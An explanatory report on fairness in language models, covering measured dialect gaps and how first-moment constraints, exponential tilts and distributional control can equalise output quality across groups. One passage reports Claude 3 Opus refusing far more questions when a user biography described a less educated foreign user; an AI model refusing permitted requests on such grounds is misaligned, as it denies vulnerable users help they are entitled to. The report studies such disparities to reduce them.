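# Training language models to give protected groups equal output quality through moment constraints

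## What equal output quality means and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that writes text, such as a chatbot's answers, after training on a very large amount of existing text. The quality of its writing can depend on who is asking or whom the text is about. Equal output quality means that average quality is the same across protected groups, which are groups of people who share an attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, that should not affect how well the system serves them.

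A developer can train a model on its usual task while requiring the average quality of its outputs to be the same for every group. Statisticians call an average the first moment, so this requirement is a first-moment constraint. Higher moments describe how quality varies around its average, and a developer can constrain those too.

### Three demands that go by the name of fairness

Fairness in a language model can mean several different things, and a developer can meet one of these requirements while failing another.

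One demand concerns proportions, such as how many of the doctors should be women if a model writes a thousand stories about doctors. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives several formal versions of this demand. In one version, a neutral word such as "doctor" must be equally likely whichever group the text mentions. In another, the word must appear with each group as often as it does in some reference collection of texts. The two versions conflict whenever the word is spread unevenly across groups in the reference collection.

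A separate requirement is that text about a group should not be derogatory. This rules out slurs and insults and, on a broader reading, stereotypes.

The rest of this report is about the remaining demand, that groups receive equally good outputs. Gallegos and colleagues list failures to meet it as "disparate system performance", meaning that a system interprets language less well, or produces less rich text, for some groups or varieties of language.

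Equal quality is independent of the other two demands. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a perfectly harmless model may still answer different groups unequally well. A model can also produce harmful output without a measurable gap in quality. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, had models answer the same prompts for users with different names. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, produced harmful gender stereotypes in more than 2% of paired stories, yet the study found no significant difference in accuracy or clarity between male and female names. Equal proportions don't guarantee equal quality either, because a model can make half the doctors in its stories women and still write worse stories about them, as a later section proves.

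### A measured gap

Researchers can measure quality cleanly across dialects because they can ask the same question in two dialects without changing its content. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) did this with 1,200 problems in programming, logic, school mathematics and planning. Each problem was written in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak. Eight models answered both versions, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

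With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the AAVE versions. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, solved 55.9% and 50.2%. Overall scores were lower on the AAVE versions in all sixteen comparisons, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points.

For GPT-5.5, the three-point drop amounts to about 37 more errors on 1,200 problems. Because the model made few errors to begin with, this raised its error rate by about a third, from 8.9% to 12.0%. Individual results also differ considerably from the averages. Llama 3 8B lost eleven points in mathematics and none in logic, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models did better in AAVE on the planning problems.

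Yang also tested whether any unusual wording would lower accuracy as much as dialect does. Scrambling characters in the standard versions or translating them into other languages lowered accuracy by 0.04 to 1.23 points on average, compared with 3.09 for dialect. Another possible cause was tokenization, the step that cuts text into pieces before the model reads it, because it handles dialect spellings less efficiently. Making nine models read character by character widened the accuracy gap in five of them and narrowed it in four. Yang concludes that at least part of the problem comes from what the models learned. This is a reason to look for a remedy in training, but Yang trained no models, so the study does not show that such a remedy works.

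### How a group enters

In these tests, the dialect of the prompt is the model's only indication of the user's ethnic group. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards the person using the system "first-person fairness". "Third-person fairness" is fairness towards people the system describes or assesses, such as job applicants.

A user's group can leave many kinds of trace in a prompt, some with more effect than others, and grammar can matter a great deal. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) put 720 prompts in six varieties of English to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Rufus responded incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases to product questions such as "Is this jacket machine washable?" When the question left out "is", as AAVE and Singaporean English often do, it responded incorrectly in 25 of 36 cases, usually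 by searching for other products. A rule-based program wrote the dialect versions, so the result shows a bias against a kind of text, as Harvey and colleagues stress. How much this bias affects actual speakers depends on how they write to a shopping assistant.

Output quality also depends on the language used. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), a model acting as judge rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently below answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The low Hindi scores seem to reflect worse answers rather than a bias against Hindi in the judge, because English answers translated into Hindi scored better than Hindi answers translated into English.

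The evidence is harder to interpret for people writing in a second language. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had a model translate Chinese prompts into English at controlled levels of fluency and gave 5,000 of the results to 34 models. They scored several aspects of fluency, each on a four-point scale. A one-point increase in one aspect was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 points in response quality on a five-point scale, while a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. One of the strongest effects came from "content", which measures how fully a prompt develops its topic. A vague request would get a worse answer whoever wrote it, so some of this gap is not obviously unfair.

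Personal details can also lead to unequal output quality. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short user biography before each question. Claude 3 Opus, now an old model, refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated foreign user, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. A name alone seems to have much less effect. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant quality difference by the race associated with a name. This is consistent with the dialect findings, because their method changes only the name and keeps the prompt the same, so it cannot detect any effect of how people write or what they ask about.

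Evidence is weaker for the other route, in which output quality depends on the group of the person the text is about. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models to explain a fixed decision, such as a rejected bank loan, and changed only the person's name or group. The study reports highly significant disparities on every measure, but its tests use the absolute size of each difference, which is positive whenever two texts differ, even if neither group tends to do worse. The signed differences show whether one group tends to do worse, and only 4 of 25 were significant. Explanations for women were about 17 words longer than those for men, and explanations for Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians. No human raters judged whether the longer explanations were better.

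The prompts a developer has to average over also depend on whether the group in question is that of the person described or that of the user. For a person described, the developer can keep the request the same and change the name. This often fails for the user's own group because, as Song and colleagues observe, groups ask different questions and users rarely state their identity. The developer would then naturally compare each group's average over its own prompts, but this mixes differences in service quality with differences in question difficulty.

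### How a language model is trained

Training happens in stages, and the standard recipe does not refer to groups in any of them.

In pre-training, software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 1.39 if it was one quarter. Training adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, to lower the average of this next-token loss over all the text.

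Such an average mostly reflects the most common kinds of text. On the paired problems, Yang found that nine pre-trained models had a loss about 0.56 higher per token in AAVE than in Standard American English. This means the models typically gave the actual next token a little over half as much probability in AAVE as in Standard American English.

The program writes by sampling, which means it draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next, so the quality a user can expect is an average over sampled answers. Viewed this way, the model is a generator, meaning a probability distribution over texts given a prompt.

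A freshly pre-trained generator continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as prompts paired with good responses.

Next they need a way to score responses automatically. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. The usual formula uses the difference between two scores to predict which response people will prefer. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%.

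In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the generator samples responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Without a brake, this could push the generator towards any text that happens to score well, however strange. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the fine-tuned original. In the form that Song and colleagues give, training maximises

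average reward − β × KL(new generator ‖ original generator).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To compute it, one samples outputs from the new generator, takes the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, and averages the results. The divergence is zero when the two generators are identical. The number β, fixed in advance, sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the old generator.

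This objective does not depend on who receives the reward. Song and colleagues note that neither the preference data nor the formula behind the reward model explicitly accounts for group fairness. A generator can therefore get a high average reward by handling most prompts very well, even if it handles a minority of them badly.

### The 80/60 example

In a hypothetical example that later sections also use, an assistant answers equally many prompts from each of two groups, A and B. The two groups' prompts are equally hard, and the judges hold every answer to the same standard. The assistant gives acceptable answers to 80% of the prompts from group A and 60% of those from group B.

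Stating this mathematically requires a quality score Q(x, y), a number that measures how good output y is for prompt x. Here Q is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other. A group's expected quality is the average of Q over the group's prompts and the answers the generator samples for them. It is 0.8 for group A and 0.6 for group B, so the quality gap is 0.2. Yang's accuracy figures are the same kind of average, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

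The assistant's average across both groups is 0.7, the same as that of an assistant that served each group acceptably 70% of the time. A developer who looked only at the average could not tell the two assistants apart. The problem is worse when the groups differ in size. If group A sent 90% of the prompts, the overall average would be 0.78, and an extra percentage point for group A would raise it nine times as much as an extra point for group B. Training that rewards only the overall average would therefore favor improving outputs for group A over improving them for group B.

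A first-moment constraint requires the two expected qualities to be equal. Higher moments are averages of higher powers of the score Q, such as its square for the second moment and its cube for the third. They add no information when Q can only be 0 or 1, because squaring or cubing either number leaves it unchanged.

When scores are graded, constraints on higher moments can detect differences that the first-moment constraint misses. Suppose judges mark answers out of ten, every answer to group A gets a 7, and half of the answers to group B get a 4 while the other half get a 10. Both groups average 7, so the first-moment constraint holds. But the average squared score is 49 for group A and 58 for group B. Users would notice the difference behind these figures, because someone in group B has an even chance of getting an answer that scores only 4.

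## Writing equal average quality as a constraint

To close the gap in the 80/60 example, a developer can add the first-moment constraint to the usual training objective:

minimise L(θ) subject to E[Q(x, y) | a] = E[Q(x, y)] for every group a.

Here θ is the model's parameters, and L(θ) is the loss the developer would have minimised without the constraint, such as the next-token loss on a collection of good answers. As before, Q(x, y) is the quality score of a sampled answer y to a prompt x. E means "the average of" and the vertical bar means "among", so E[Q(x, y) | a] is group a's expected quality, or q(a) for short. The right-hand side is the average quality over all users, with each group weighted by its share of the prompts.

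### What changes during training

Training changes q(a) only through the answers that the generator samples, since the prompts, the group labels and the scoring rule stay fixed.

Next-token loss is an average over a fixed collection of texts, and changing θ changes the probability the model gives each text. The constraint is an average over answers the model generates, so changing θ changes how often each answer appears in it. A developer therefore needs to generate new answers as training goes on, which makes the constraint harder to estimate than the loss.

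The right-hand side also changes, because it is an average of the groups' averages, weighted by their shares of the prompts. In the 80/60 example with equally large groups, A is 0.1 above the overall average and B is 0.1 below. If A sends 90% of the prompts, A is only 0.02 above and B is 0.18 below, although the gap between the groups is the same.

The constraint is fairly easy to handle in theory because, for given prompts, q(a) is a weighted sum of the probabilities that the generator gives to the possible answers, with the quality scores as weights. If a developer tossed a fair coin to decide which of two generators answers each prompt, every group's expected quality would be exactly halfway between its values under the two. However, averaging two models' parameters does not in general average their quality.

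The constraint also requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which reward models do not guarantee. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with a closely related objective in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They trained a small language model on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and added the penalty ½(μ − μ′)² for each pair, where μ and μ′ are the expected rewards of the model's answers to the two prompts. But a reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the reward of every answer to one prompt would shift μ − μ′ by five without changing the reward model's training loss.

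In a second version, Demir and colleagues therefore swapped words such as "she" and "he" and then scored both sets of answers under the same prompt, so that any such constant cancels. This fix requires matched prompts. To compare averages over quite different prompts, a developer needs a score with a fixed meaning, such as whether an answer is correct.

### Equality or a fixed target

The constraint requires the groups to have the same average quality, but it does not set how high that average must be. Averages of 0.8 and 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, or 0 and 0 all satisfy it, so a generator that gave everyone useless answers would too. Only the loss pushes training away from such solutions.

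A developer can instead set a level that every group must reach. In *Fair Regression*, Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) studied programs that predict a number, such as a student's grade average, and required each group's average loss to stay below a ceiling. The equivalent for quality is a floor. With a floor of 70%, the assistant in the 80/60 example would have to gain ten points for group B but could keep its 80% for group A. Agarwal and colleagues argue that requiring equal losses can lower performance in every group to the level of the group that is hardest to predict, whereas a ceiling does not.

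Some generator always satisfies an equality requirement, even if it is a useless one, but a floor may be impossible to meet. Agarwal and colleagues treat an unreachable floor as a useful diagnosis, because it shows that the group needs more data or that the system needs better information about its members. However, a floor of 0.7 still allows a gap of ten points. Requiring exactly 0.75 for both groups would remove the gap, but the assistant would have to serve group A five points worse than before.

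### How close, and to which group

In practice developers replace exact equality with a tolerance. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons, both for programs that make yes-or-no predictions. Equality in a sample almost never means equality in the whole population, and requiring exact equality in a sample can rule out nearly every useful predictor. For example, if a sample contains two people from one group and three from another, the rate of "yes" can be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the rates match only when everyone or no one in the sample gets a "yes".

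The arithmetic problem is largely absent for a language model, because its probabilities, and therefore its expected quality, can change by tiny amounts. The sampling problem remains, since the training prompts are only a sample of what each group will ask.

With a tolerance, it matters which groups the developer compares. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and four age bands make 48 combined groups and 1,128 pairs. Instead of comparing every pair, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, compare every other group with one reference group, which would take 47 comparisons here. They call the choice of reference group arbitrary.

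The choice of reference group does not matter under exact equality, but it can matter when the constraint allows a tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and three groups have expected qualities of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75. With the middle group as the reference, both comparisons pass, although the outer groups differ by 0.10. With either outer group as the reference, the same generator fails. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) states the general bound, though it applies the reference-group comparison to a reward model rather than a generator. If two groups may differ from the reference by up to γ₁ and γ₂, they may differ from each other by up to γ₁ + γ₂, which is 2γ when all groups have the same tolerance γ.

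Halving the tolerance would guarantee that no two groups differ by more than γ, but it would also reject some generators that meet that standard. Comparing each group with a number c, instead of with a reference group, gives the same guarantee without rejecting those generators. This works because the groups' expected qualities all lie within γ of one another exactly when some c lies within γ/2 of each of them. Training can treat c as another parameter, so 48 groups need 48 comparisons.

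Comparing each group with the overall average makes the allowed gap between groups depend on their sizes, because a larger group pulls the average towards itself. A tolerance of 0.05 around the overall average allows a gap of up to 0.10 between two equally large groups, but only about 0.056 when one of two groups sends 90% of the prompts.

A tolerance can also apply to a ratio. The US "four-fifths rule" for hiring, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the rule were applied to quality, the 80/60 assistant would fail because its ratio is 75%. GPT-5.5 would pass easily on Yang's paired problems, even though it made about a third more errors in AAVE. For systems that rarely fail, a limit on the ratio of error rates is much stricter than a limit on the ratio of success rates.

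### Whose prompts

The average q(a) depends on which prompts represent group a. Fitzsimons, Al Ali and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Fair Regression*, write the equality of averages in a form that makes this visible. Adapted to a language model, it is

Σ (p_A(x) − p_B(x)) f(x) = 0,

where the sum runs over all prompts x, p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the shares of each group's prompts that are x, and f(x) is the generator's expected quality on x.

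If both groups send the same prompts in the same proportions, every term is zero and any generator satisfies the constraint. A test with shared questions can therefore find a gap only if the prompts carry some trace of the group, such as a name or a dialect, as they do in matched pairs. Requiring a zero gap for every pair is stricter than requiring equal group averages. It makes the averages over those prompts equal, but the averages can also be equal when one pair favours A and another favours B.

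Song and colleagues object that a model can pass a matched test by ignoring the group and still answer one group's typical questions badly. Their definition uses each group's own prompts, but it assumes that true quality is equal across groups. To make this assumption plausible when testing reward models, they scored abstracts that experts in eight academic fields had written for their own papers. There is no similar reason to assume equal quality with ordinary users' questions.

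### Questions of different difficulty

The 80/60 example assumed that both groups' prompts are equally hard. If they aren't, an assistant that treats both groups alike can produce the same figures. In the first case below, the assistant answers 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones acceptably for both groups. In the second, it serves group A worse than group B at both levels of difficulty.

| Case | Group | Share of easy questions | Quality on easy questions | Quality on hard questions | Average quality |
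|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal service | A | 75% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Equal service | B | 25% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Unequal service | A | 75% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Unequal service | B | 25% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The equal service violates the first-moment constraint, while the unequal one satisfies it. If an assistant treats both groups alike, with quality e on easy questions and h on hard ones, the gap between the groups' averages is 0.5 × (e − h). The constraint therefore holds only if the assistant answers hard questions exactly as well as easy ones. Training could achieve that by improving the answers to hard questions or by worsening the answers to easy ones.

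The remedy is to compare the groups within each level of difficulty:

E[Q(x, y) | a, z] = E[Q(x, y) | z] for every group a and every level z.

The first case satisfies this version of the constraint, and the second violates it. This version needs more data because 48 groups and five levels of difficulty make 240 averages to estimate.

Differences in difficulty can matter a lot in practice, as in web search. Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, analysed 32 million views of results pages on Microsoft's Bing. Older users did better on all four measures of satisfaction, such as how rarely people had to rephrase a search. But they also made more searches for a particular website, which are usually less ambiguous, and fewer rare searches. When Mehrotra and colleagues compared only people who had typed the same query,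 seen the same results and ended on the same page, most of the difference between age groups disappeared.

Men and women showed no difference even in the raw figures. Mehrotra and colleagues did not take this as proof of equal satisfaction, because a difference in what men and women searched for could have offset a real difference in satisfaction. The matching also kept only 1.2 million of the 32 million views, mostly of popular queries, so it provides little evidence about rare searches.

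Difficulty also needs a measure that doesn't depend only on how often the model fails. Otherwise, the model's weakness on topics that one group asks about would count as difficulty and make the quality gap look justified. Mehrotra and colleagues ranked queries by satisfaction within each demographic group and averaged the ranks, so that no single group's results determined a query's difficulty. But a query that Bing handled badly for everyone still counted as hard.

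A developer might also treat differences other than difficulty as legitimate. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) brings many fairness criteria under one definition, which requires outcomes to have the same distribution in every group once some variable z is held fixed. The choice of z determines how much the constraint can detect. If z were the entire prompt, any generator that receives only the prompt would pass, because the group could affect the answer only through the prompt. If z included dialect, the gap that Yang measured would, by definition, not count as a violation.

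This gives whoever chooses z considerable power. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision maker can use the choice to game the criterion, and recommends leaving the choice to domain experts or legal officers. Demir and colleagues worked with domain experts on rules for labelling about 2,500 pairs of prompts. A pair was "invariant" if both prompts should get the same response, "dependent" if a good response needs the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either approach is acceptable. Their main experiments applied the penalty only to invariant pairs, so it would not apply to a medical question whose answer differs by sex, for example.

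### From fair classifiers to language models

The constraint comes from work on classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories, such as borrowers who will repay a loan and borrowers who will not. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed that many fairness criteria have the common form

M μ(h) ≤ c.

Here h is the classifier and μ(h) is a list of conditional moments, which are averages over the cases that meet some condition, such as belonging to group a. The matrix M adds and subtracts these averages, and c lists the tolerances. Equality requires two rows of M per group, one to keep the group's average from exceeding the overall average and one to keep it from falling below. The developer can allow for sampling error by increasing each tolerance.

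Overall accuracy equality, one of the criteria that fit this form, requires the classifier to be right equally often in every group. Replacing the "right" or "wrong" mark with a quality score turns it into the first-moment constraint on a language model. Demographic parity, the more familiar criterion, compares how often each group gets a "yes", whether or not it is correct.

The form requires that the condition selecting the cases not depend on the classifier. A chatbot developer who averaged quality only over the questions a model agreed to answer would break this rule, and the comparison would miss unequal refusals like those Poole-Dayan and colleagues found. The developer can include refusals by giving each one a quality score.

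The software library Fairlearn still uses this form. It represents each constraint as a "Moment" object, with one function that calculates the current violations and another that returns the permitted ones. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the form to classifiers with more than two categories and to several fairness criteria at once. These tools apply to classifiers and similar predictors. Language models are harder to constrain this way because their outputs are sampled texts, which a person or a program has to score.

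### Why equal averages are weaker than independence

When the quality score is yes-or-no, equal averages are enough to make the whole score distribution equal across groups. Quality is then statistically independent of group, so knowing an answer's score doesn't help predict the group of the person who received it.

With graded scores, equal averages do not guarantee that scores are independent of group. In the earlier example with marks out of ten, the averages are equal, yet you can tell the group from a single mark because only group A gets 7s. Independence does imply equal averages, as *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) sets out.

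Del Barrio and colleagues also express the weaker condition as zero covariance between the score and the group, where covariance measures whether the two rise and fall together. With two groups, this is equivalent to equal averages. If a share p of the prompts comes from group A, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the quality gap, or 0.05 in the 80/60 example with equally large groups. With more than two groups, the covariance can be zero even when the averages differ. This happens, for example, if three equally large groups are coded 0, 1 and 2 and have expected qualities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. Comparing the group averages directly avoids this problem.

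Requiring two groups to have equal average quality is weaker than requiring their distributions to be equal. Suppose judges mark answers from one to five. To make the distributions equal, a developer could require each mark to be equally common in both groups, following Boubekraoui and colleagues, who write one equation for each category. Four of the five equations are independent, since the shares must add up to one. Requiring equal averages takes only one equation. For a score that can take any value in a range, Agarwal and colleagues require the share of scores above every possible threshold to match. This gives infinitely many equations, which their algorithm approximates with a grid of thresholds.

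Researchers often don't require equal distributions across groups, because such a strong requirement can keep a model from fitting its data well. Fitzsimons and colleagues chose equal averages for this reason. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, take a middle course and require equality only at a few chosen thresholds or quantiles. A developer could, for instance, require that the same share of answers in each group score below 5. The example with marks of 4, 7 and 10 would fail this condition.

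## The closest model that satisfies the constraint

Many generators give two groups the same average quality. A developer can choose the one closest to the original model, because the original already writes fluent text and a small change risks less of that fluency than a large one. "Closest" means having the smallest KL divergence from the original, the same measure used to restrain the generator in reinforcement learning. If this divergence is the loss L(θ) and the generator can be any probability distribution over texts, the problem has an exact algebraic solution.

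### Tilting the original distribution

Take a single prompt and a fixed target t for the expected quality of its answers. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original generator gives to answer y, and p(y) the probability that the new one gives it. The problem is to

minimise Σ p(y) log[p(y)/p₀(y)] subject to Σ p(y) Q(y) = t and Σ p(y) = 1.

The standard technique multiplies each constraint by an unknown number, a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the loss. With multiplier λ for quality and ν for the sum of the probabilities, the derivative with respect to each p(y) is zero when

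log[p(y)/p₀(y)] + 1 − λQ(y) − ν = 0.

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = p₀(y) exp(λQ(y)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This reweighting is an exponential tilt. A positive λ makes good answers more likely, a negative λ makes them less likely, and λ = 0 gives back the original. Two answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the tilt changes how often each score occurs and nothing about the mix of answers behind it.

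With a yes-or-no score, the tilt multiplies the odds of an acceptable answer by exp(λ). Odds are the ratio of acceptable to unacceptable answers, so if 60% of answers are acceptable, the odds are 1.5. The tilt therefore adds λ to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. To raise the share of acceptable answers from 60% to 70%, the tilt must raise the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.85, so λ is 0.44.

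Setting derivatives to zero does not by itself prove that the tilt is the closest solution, but a short argument does. Let c be any other distribution with expected quality t. The quantity log[p(y)/p₀(y)] equals λQ(y) − log Z, so its average depends only on expected quality and is the same under c as under p. It follows that

KL(c ‖ p₀) = KL(c ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ p₀).

The first term on the right is positive unless c and p are identical, so every alternative is further from the original than p is. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) applies this result to language models and calls the equation the Pythagorean identity, because the divergences add up as squared distances do in a right-angled triangle.

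### When a suitable λ exists

Expected quality rises with λ, at a rate equal to the variance of the score. It approaches the highest score the original model can produce as λ grows and the lowest as λ falls, so exactly one λ meets each target strictly between those two scores. With several constraints, the targets must lie in the relative interior of the set of averages that reweighting the original model can reach, which roughly means inside that set and not on its edge (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025, *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*).

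A target at the edge of the achievable range requires an infinite λ. For example, if a developer requires every answer to be acceptable, the closest generator is the original with all unacceptable answers deleted and the remaining probabilities scaled up. A target outside the range has no solution. Reweighting also can't change the average score when all answers score the same, as with the group whose answers all got 7 out of 10.

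In practice, a tilt is a poor way to give a model an ability it lacks, although in theory it can reach almost any target because a language model normally gives every text some probability. If one in a million samples is acceptable, raising that share to 50% takes a λ of 13.8, and half of the new generator's output would be text that the original almost never produces.

### The 80/60 example

With two groups, the averages only have to match, so there is no fixed target t. The loss is now the divergence averaged over all prompts, so if w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of the prompts, the developer minimises

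w_A D_A + w_B D_B subject to q(A) = q(B),

where D_A and D_B are the average divergences on each group's prompts. The same derivation produces a tilt for each group, λ_A and λ_B, with

w_A λ_A + w_B λ_B = 0.

One group's answers therefore get better and the other's get worse.

For the 80/60 assistant, suppose every prompt from group A has an 80% chance of an acceptable answer and every prompt from group B has a 60% chance. The log-odds are 1.386 and 0.405. Both groups must end at the same log-odds. Since the weighted tilts cancel, that value is the weighted average of the two starting values. With equal shares, it is 0.896, which corresponds to a 71% chance of an acceptable answer.

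| Share of prompts from A | Common quality | Tilt for A | Tilt for B | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71.0% | −0.49 | +0.49 | −9.0 points | +11.0 points |
| 90% | 78.4% | −0.10 | +0.88 | −1.6 points | +18.4 points |

Group A gets worse answers because any change to the answers increases the KL divergence, whether the change helps or harms the user. Raising B to 80% and leaving A alone would also satisfy the constraint, but with equal shares the divergence would be 0.046, compared with 0.025 for moving both groups to 71%. Lowering A to 60% and leaving B alone would give a divergence of 0.052.

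When A sends 90% of the prompts, a change to A's answers counts nine times as much as the same change to B's, so nearly all the change is to B's answers. Raising B all the way to 80% would put the model only about 9% farther from the original than the closest model that satisfies the constraint.

The smaller group moves further even if it started out better served. If the group with 90% of the prompts had started at 60% and the small group at 80%, they would meet at about 62%, and the small group would lose almost 18 points.

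The 71% also depends on every prompt in a group having the same chance of success. Suppose B's average of 60% comes from two equally common kinds of prompt, one with a 90% chance of success and one with 30%. A given tilt then raises B's average by less, and the groups meet at about 69%, with tilts of −0.59 and +0.59. If the assistant always succeeds on some prompts and always fails on the rest, no tilt changes either average, so the groups cannot meet.

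So far each prompt has come from only one group. When both groups send the same prompt x and nothing in it reveals the sender, the generator must treat them alike, and the tilt becomes

λ(x) = μ (p_A(x) − p_B(x)) / p(x),

where μ is a single multiplier and p(x) is the prompt's share of all traffic. The difference in the numerator is the one in Fitzsimons and colleagues' version of the constraint. A prompt that both groups send equally often gets no tilt, while the prompts most typical of one group get the largest.

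The direction of the divergence also slightly affects the success rate the groups end up sharing. Next-token training on text sampled from the original model would minimise KL(original ‖ new) instead of KL(new ‖ original). Both groups would then have a success rate equal to the ordinary weighted average of their original rates, which is 70% with equal shares and 78% when group A sends 90% of the prompts.

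### The same tilt in ordinary reward training

Standard reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also produces an exponential tilt. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) gives its ideal outcome as the original distribution multiplied by exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) therefore treats this kind of training as a special case of matching a target distribution.

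In reward training the developer chooses β and accepts whatever average quality results, whereas with a moment constraint the developer sets the average, which determines λ.

This explains why reward training alone does not equalise the groups. If the reward is the quality score and β is 1, training adds 1 to both groups' log-odds. The 80/60 assistant would improve to 92% for A and 80% for B. The gap would shrink from 20 points to 11 because A starts closer to 100%, but the odds of success would still be 2.7 times as high for A as for B.

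A developer can combine the reward with the equality constraint. The two tilts then average 1/β instead of zero. With equal shares and β = 1, both groups would reach 87%. With β = 2, both would reach 80%, so A would stay almost where it started and B would gain 20 points. Group A therefore loses quality in the table above because the objective only minimises divergence, and an objective that also rewards quality can avoid this loss.

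### Generation with distributional control

Khalifa and colleagues introduced these moment constraints for pretrained language models under the name "generation with distributional control". They wanted to control properties of a whole collection of texts, such as the share of biographies that are about women. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) argue that existing techniques evaluated each text separately and could only push all texts in the same direction, which would replace one bias with another.

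In principle, reward training can also produce a target proportion, because its solution has the same form, but the developer would have to find the one value of β that gives that proportion. With distributional control, the developer specifies the proportion directly.

The main experiments used GPT-2 small, an early language model with 117 million parameters, after further training on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. About 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were about women, based on a comparison of female and male pronoun counts. Khalifa and colleagues set a target of 50%. The log-odds formula gives a λ of 2.53 for this target, which multiplies the weight of each biography of a woman by 12.5 relative to one of a man.

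The first of the method's two stages finds λ. The researchers drew 20,000 texts from the original model and weighted each by exp(λ × feature), where the feature was 1 for a woman and 0 otherwise. They then adjusted λ until the weighted average of the feature was near the target. The same procedure works for several features at once, each with its own λ, and for graded features such as a classifier's score.

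The second stage has to turn the tilted distribution into a model that can generate text. The tilt specifies how much to reweight a finished text, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Sampling exactly from the tilted distribution would therefore require computing, for every possible next token, the average of exp(λ × feature) over all the ways the text could continue.

Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to imitate the tilted distribution. Each training step samples a text and makes the copy more likely to produce it, by an amount proportional to the text's tilted weight divided by its probability under the model that it was sampled from. The samples come from the original model at first. Whenever the copy gets closer to the tilted distribution than the current source of samples, it becomes the new source. Switching the source speeds up training most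 when the desired feature is rare.

### How close the trained models came

After training, 36.7% of the biographies were about women, well short of 50%. A second experiment set four targets together:

| Subject of biography | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

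Every share moved toward its target, but the share for the rarest subject got only about halfway there. When the researchers required all biographies to be about one profession and half of them to be about women, between 29% and 38% ended up being about women.

Loose fitting of λ may explain part of the shortfall. The search stopped once the squared error fell below 0.01, which allows an error of up to ten percentage points for a single target. The second stage seems to matter more, judging by a follow-up study that shares two authors with the original.

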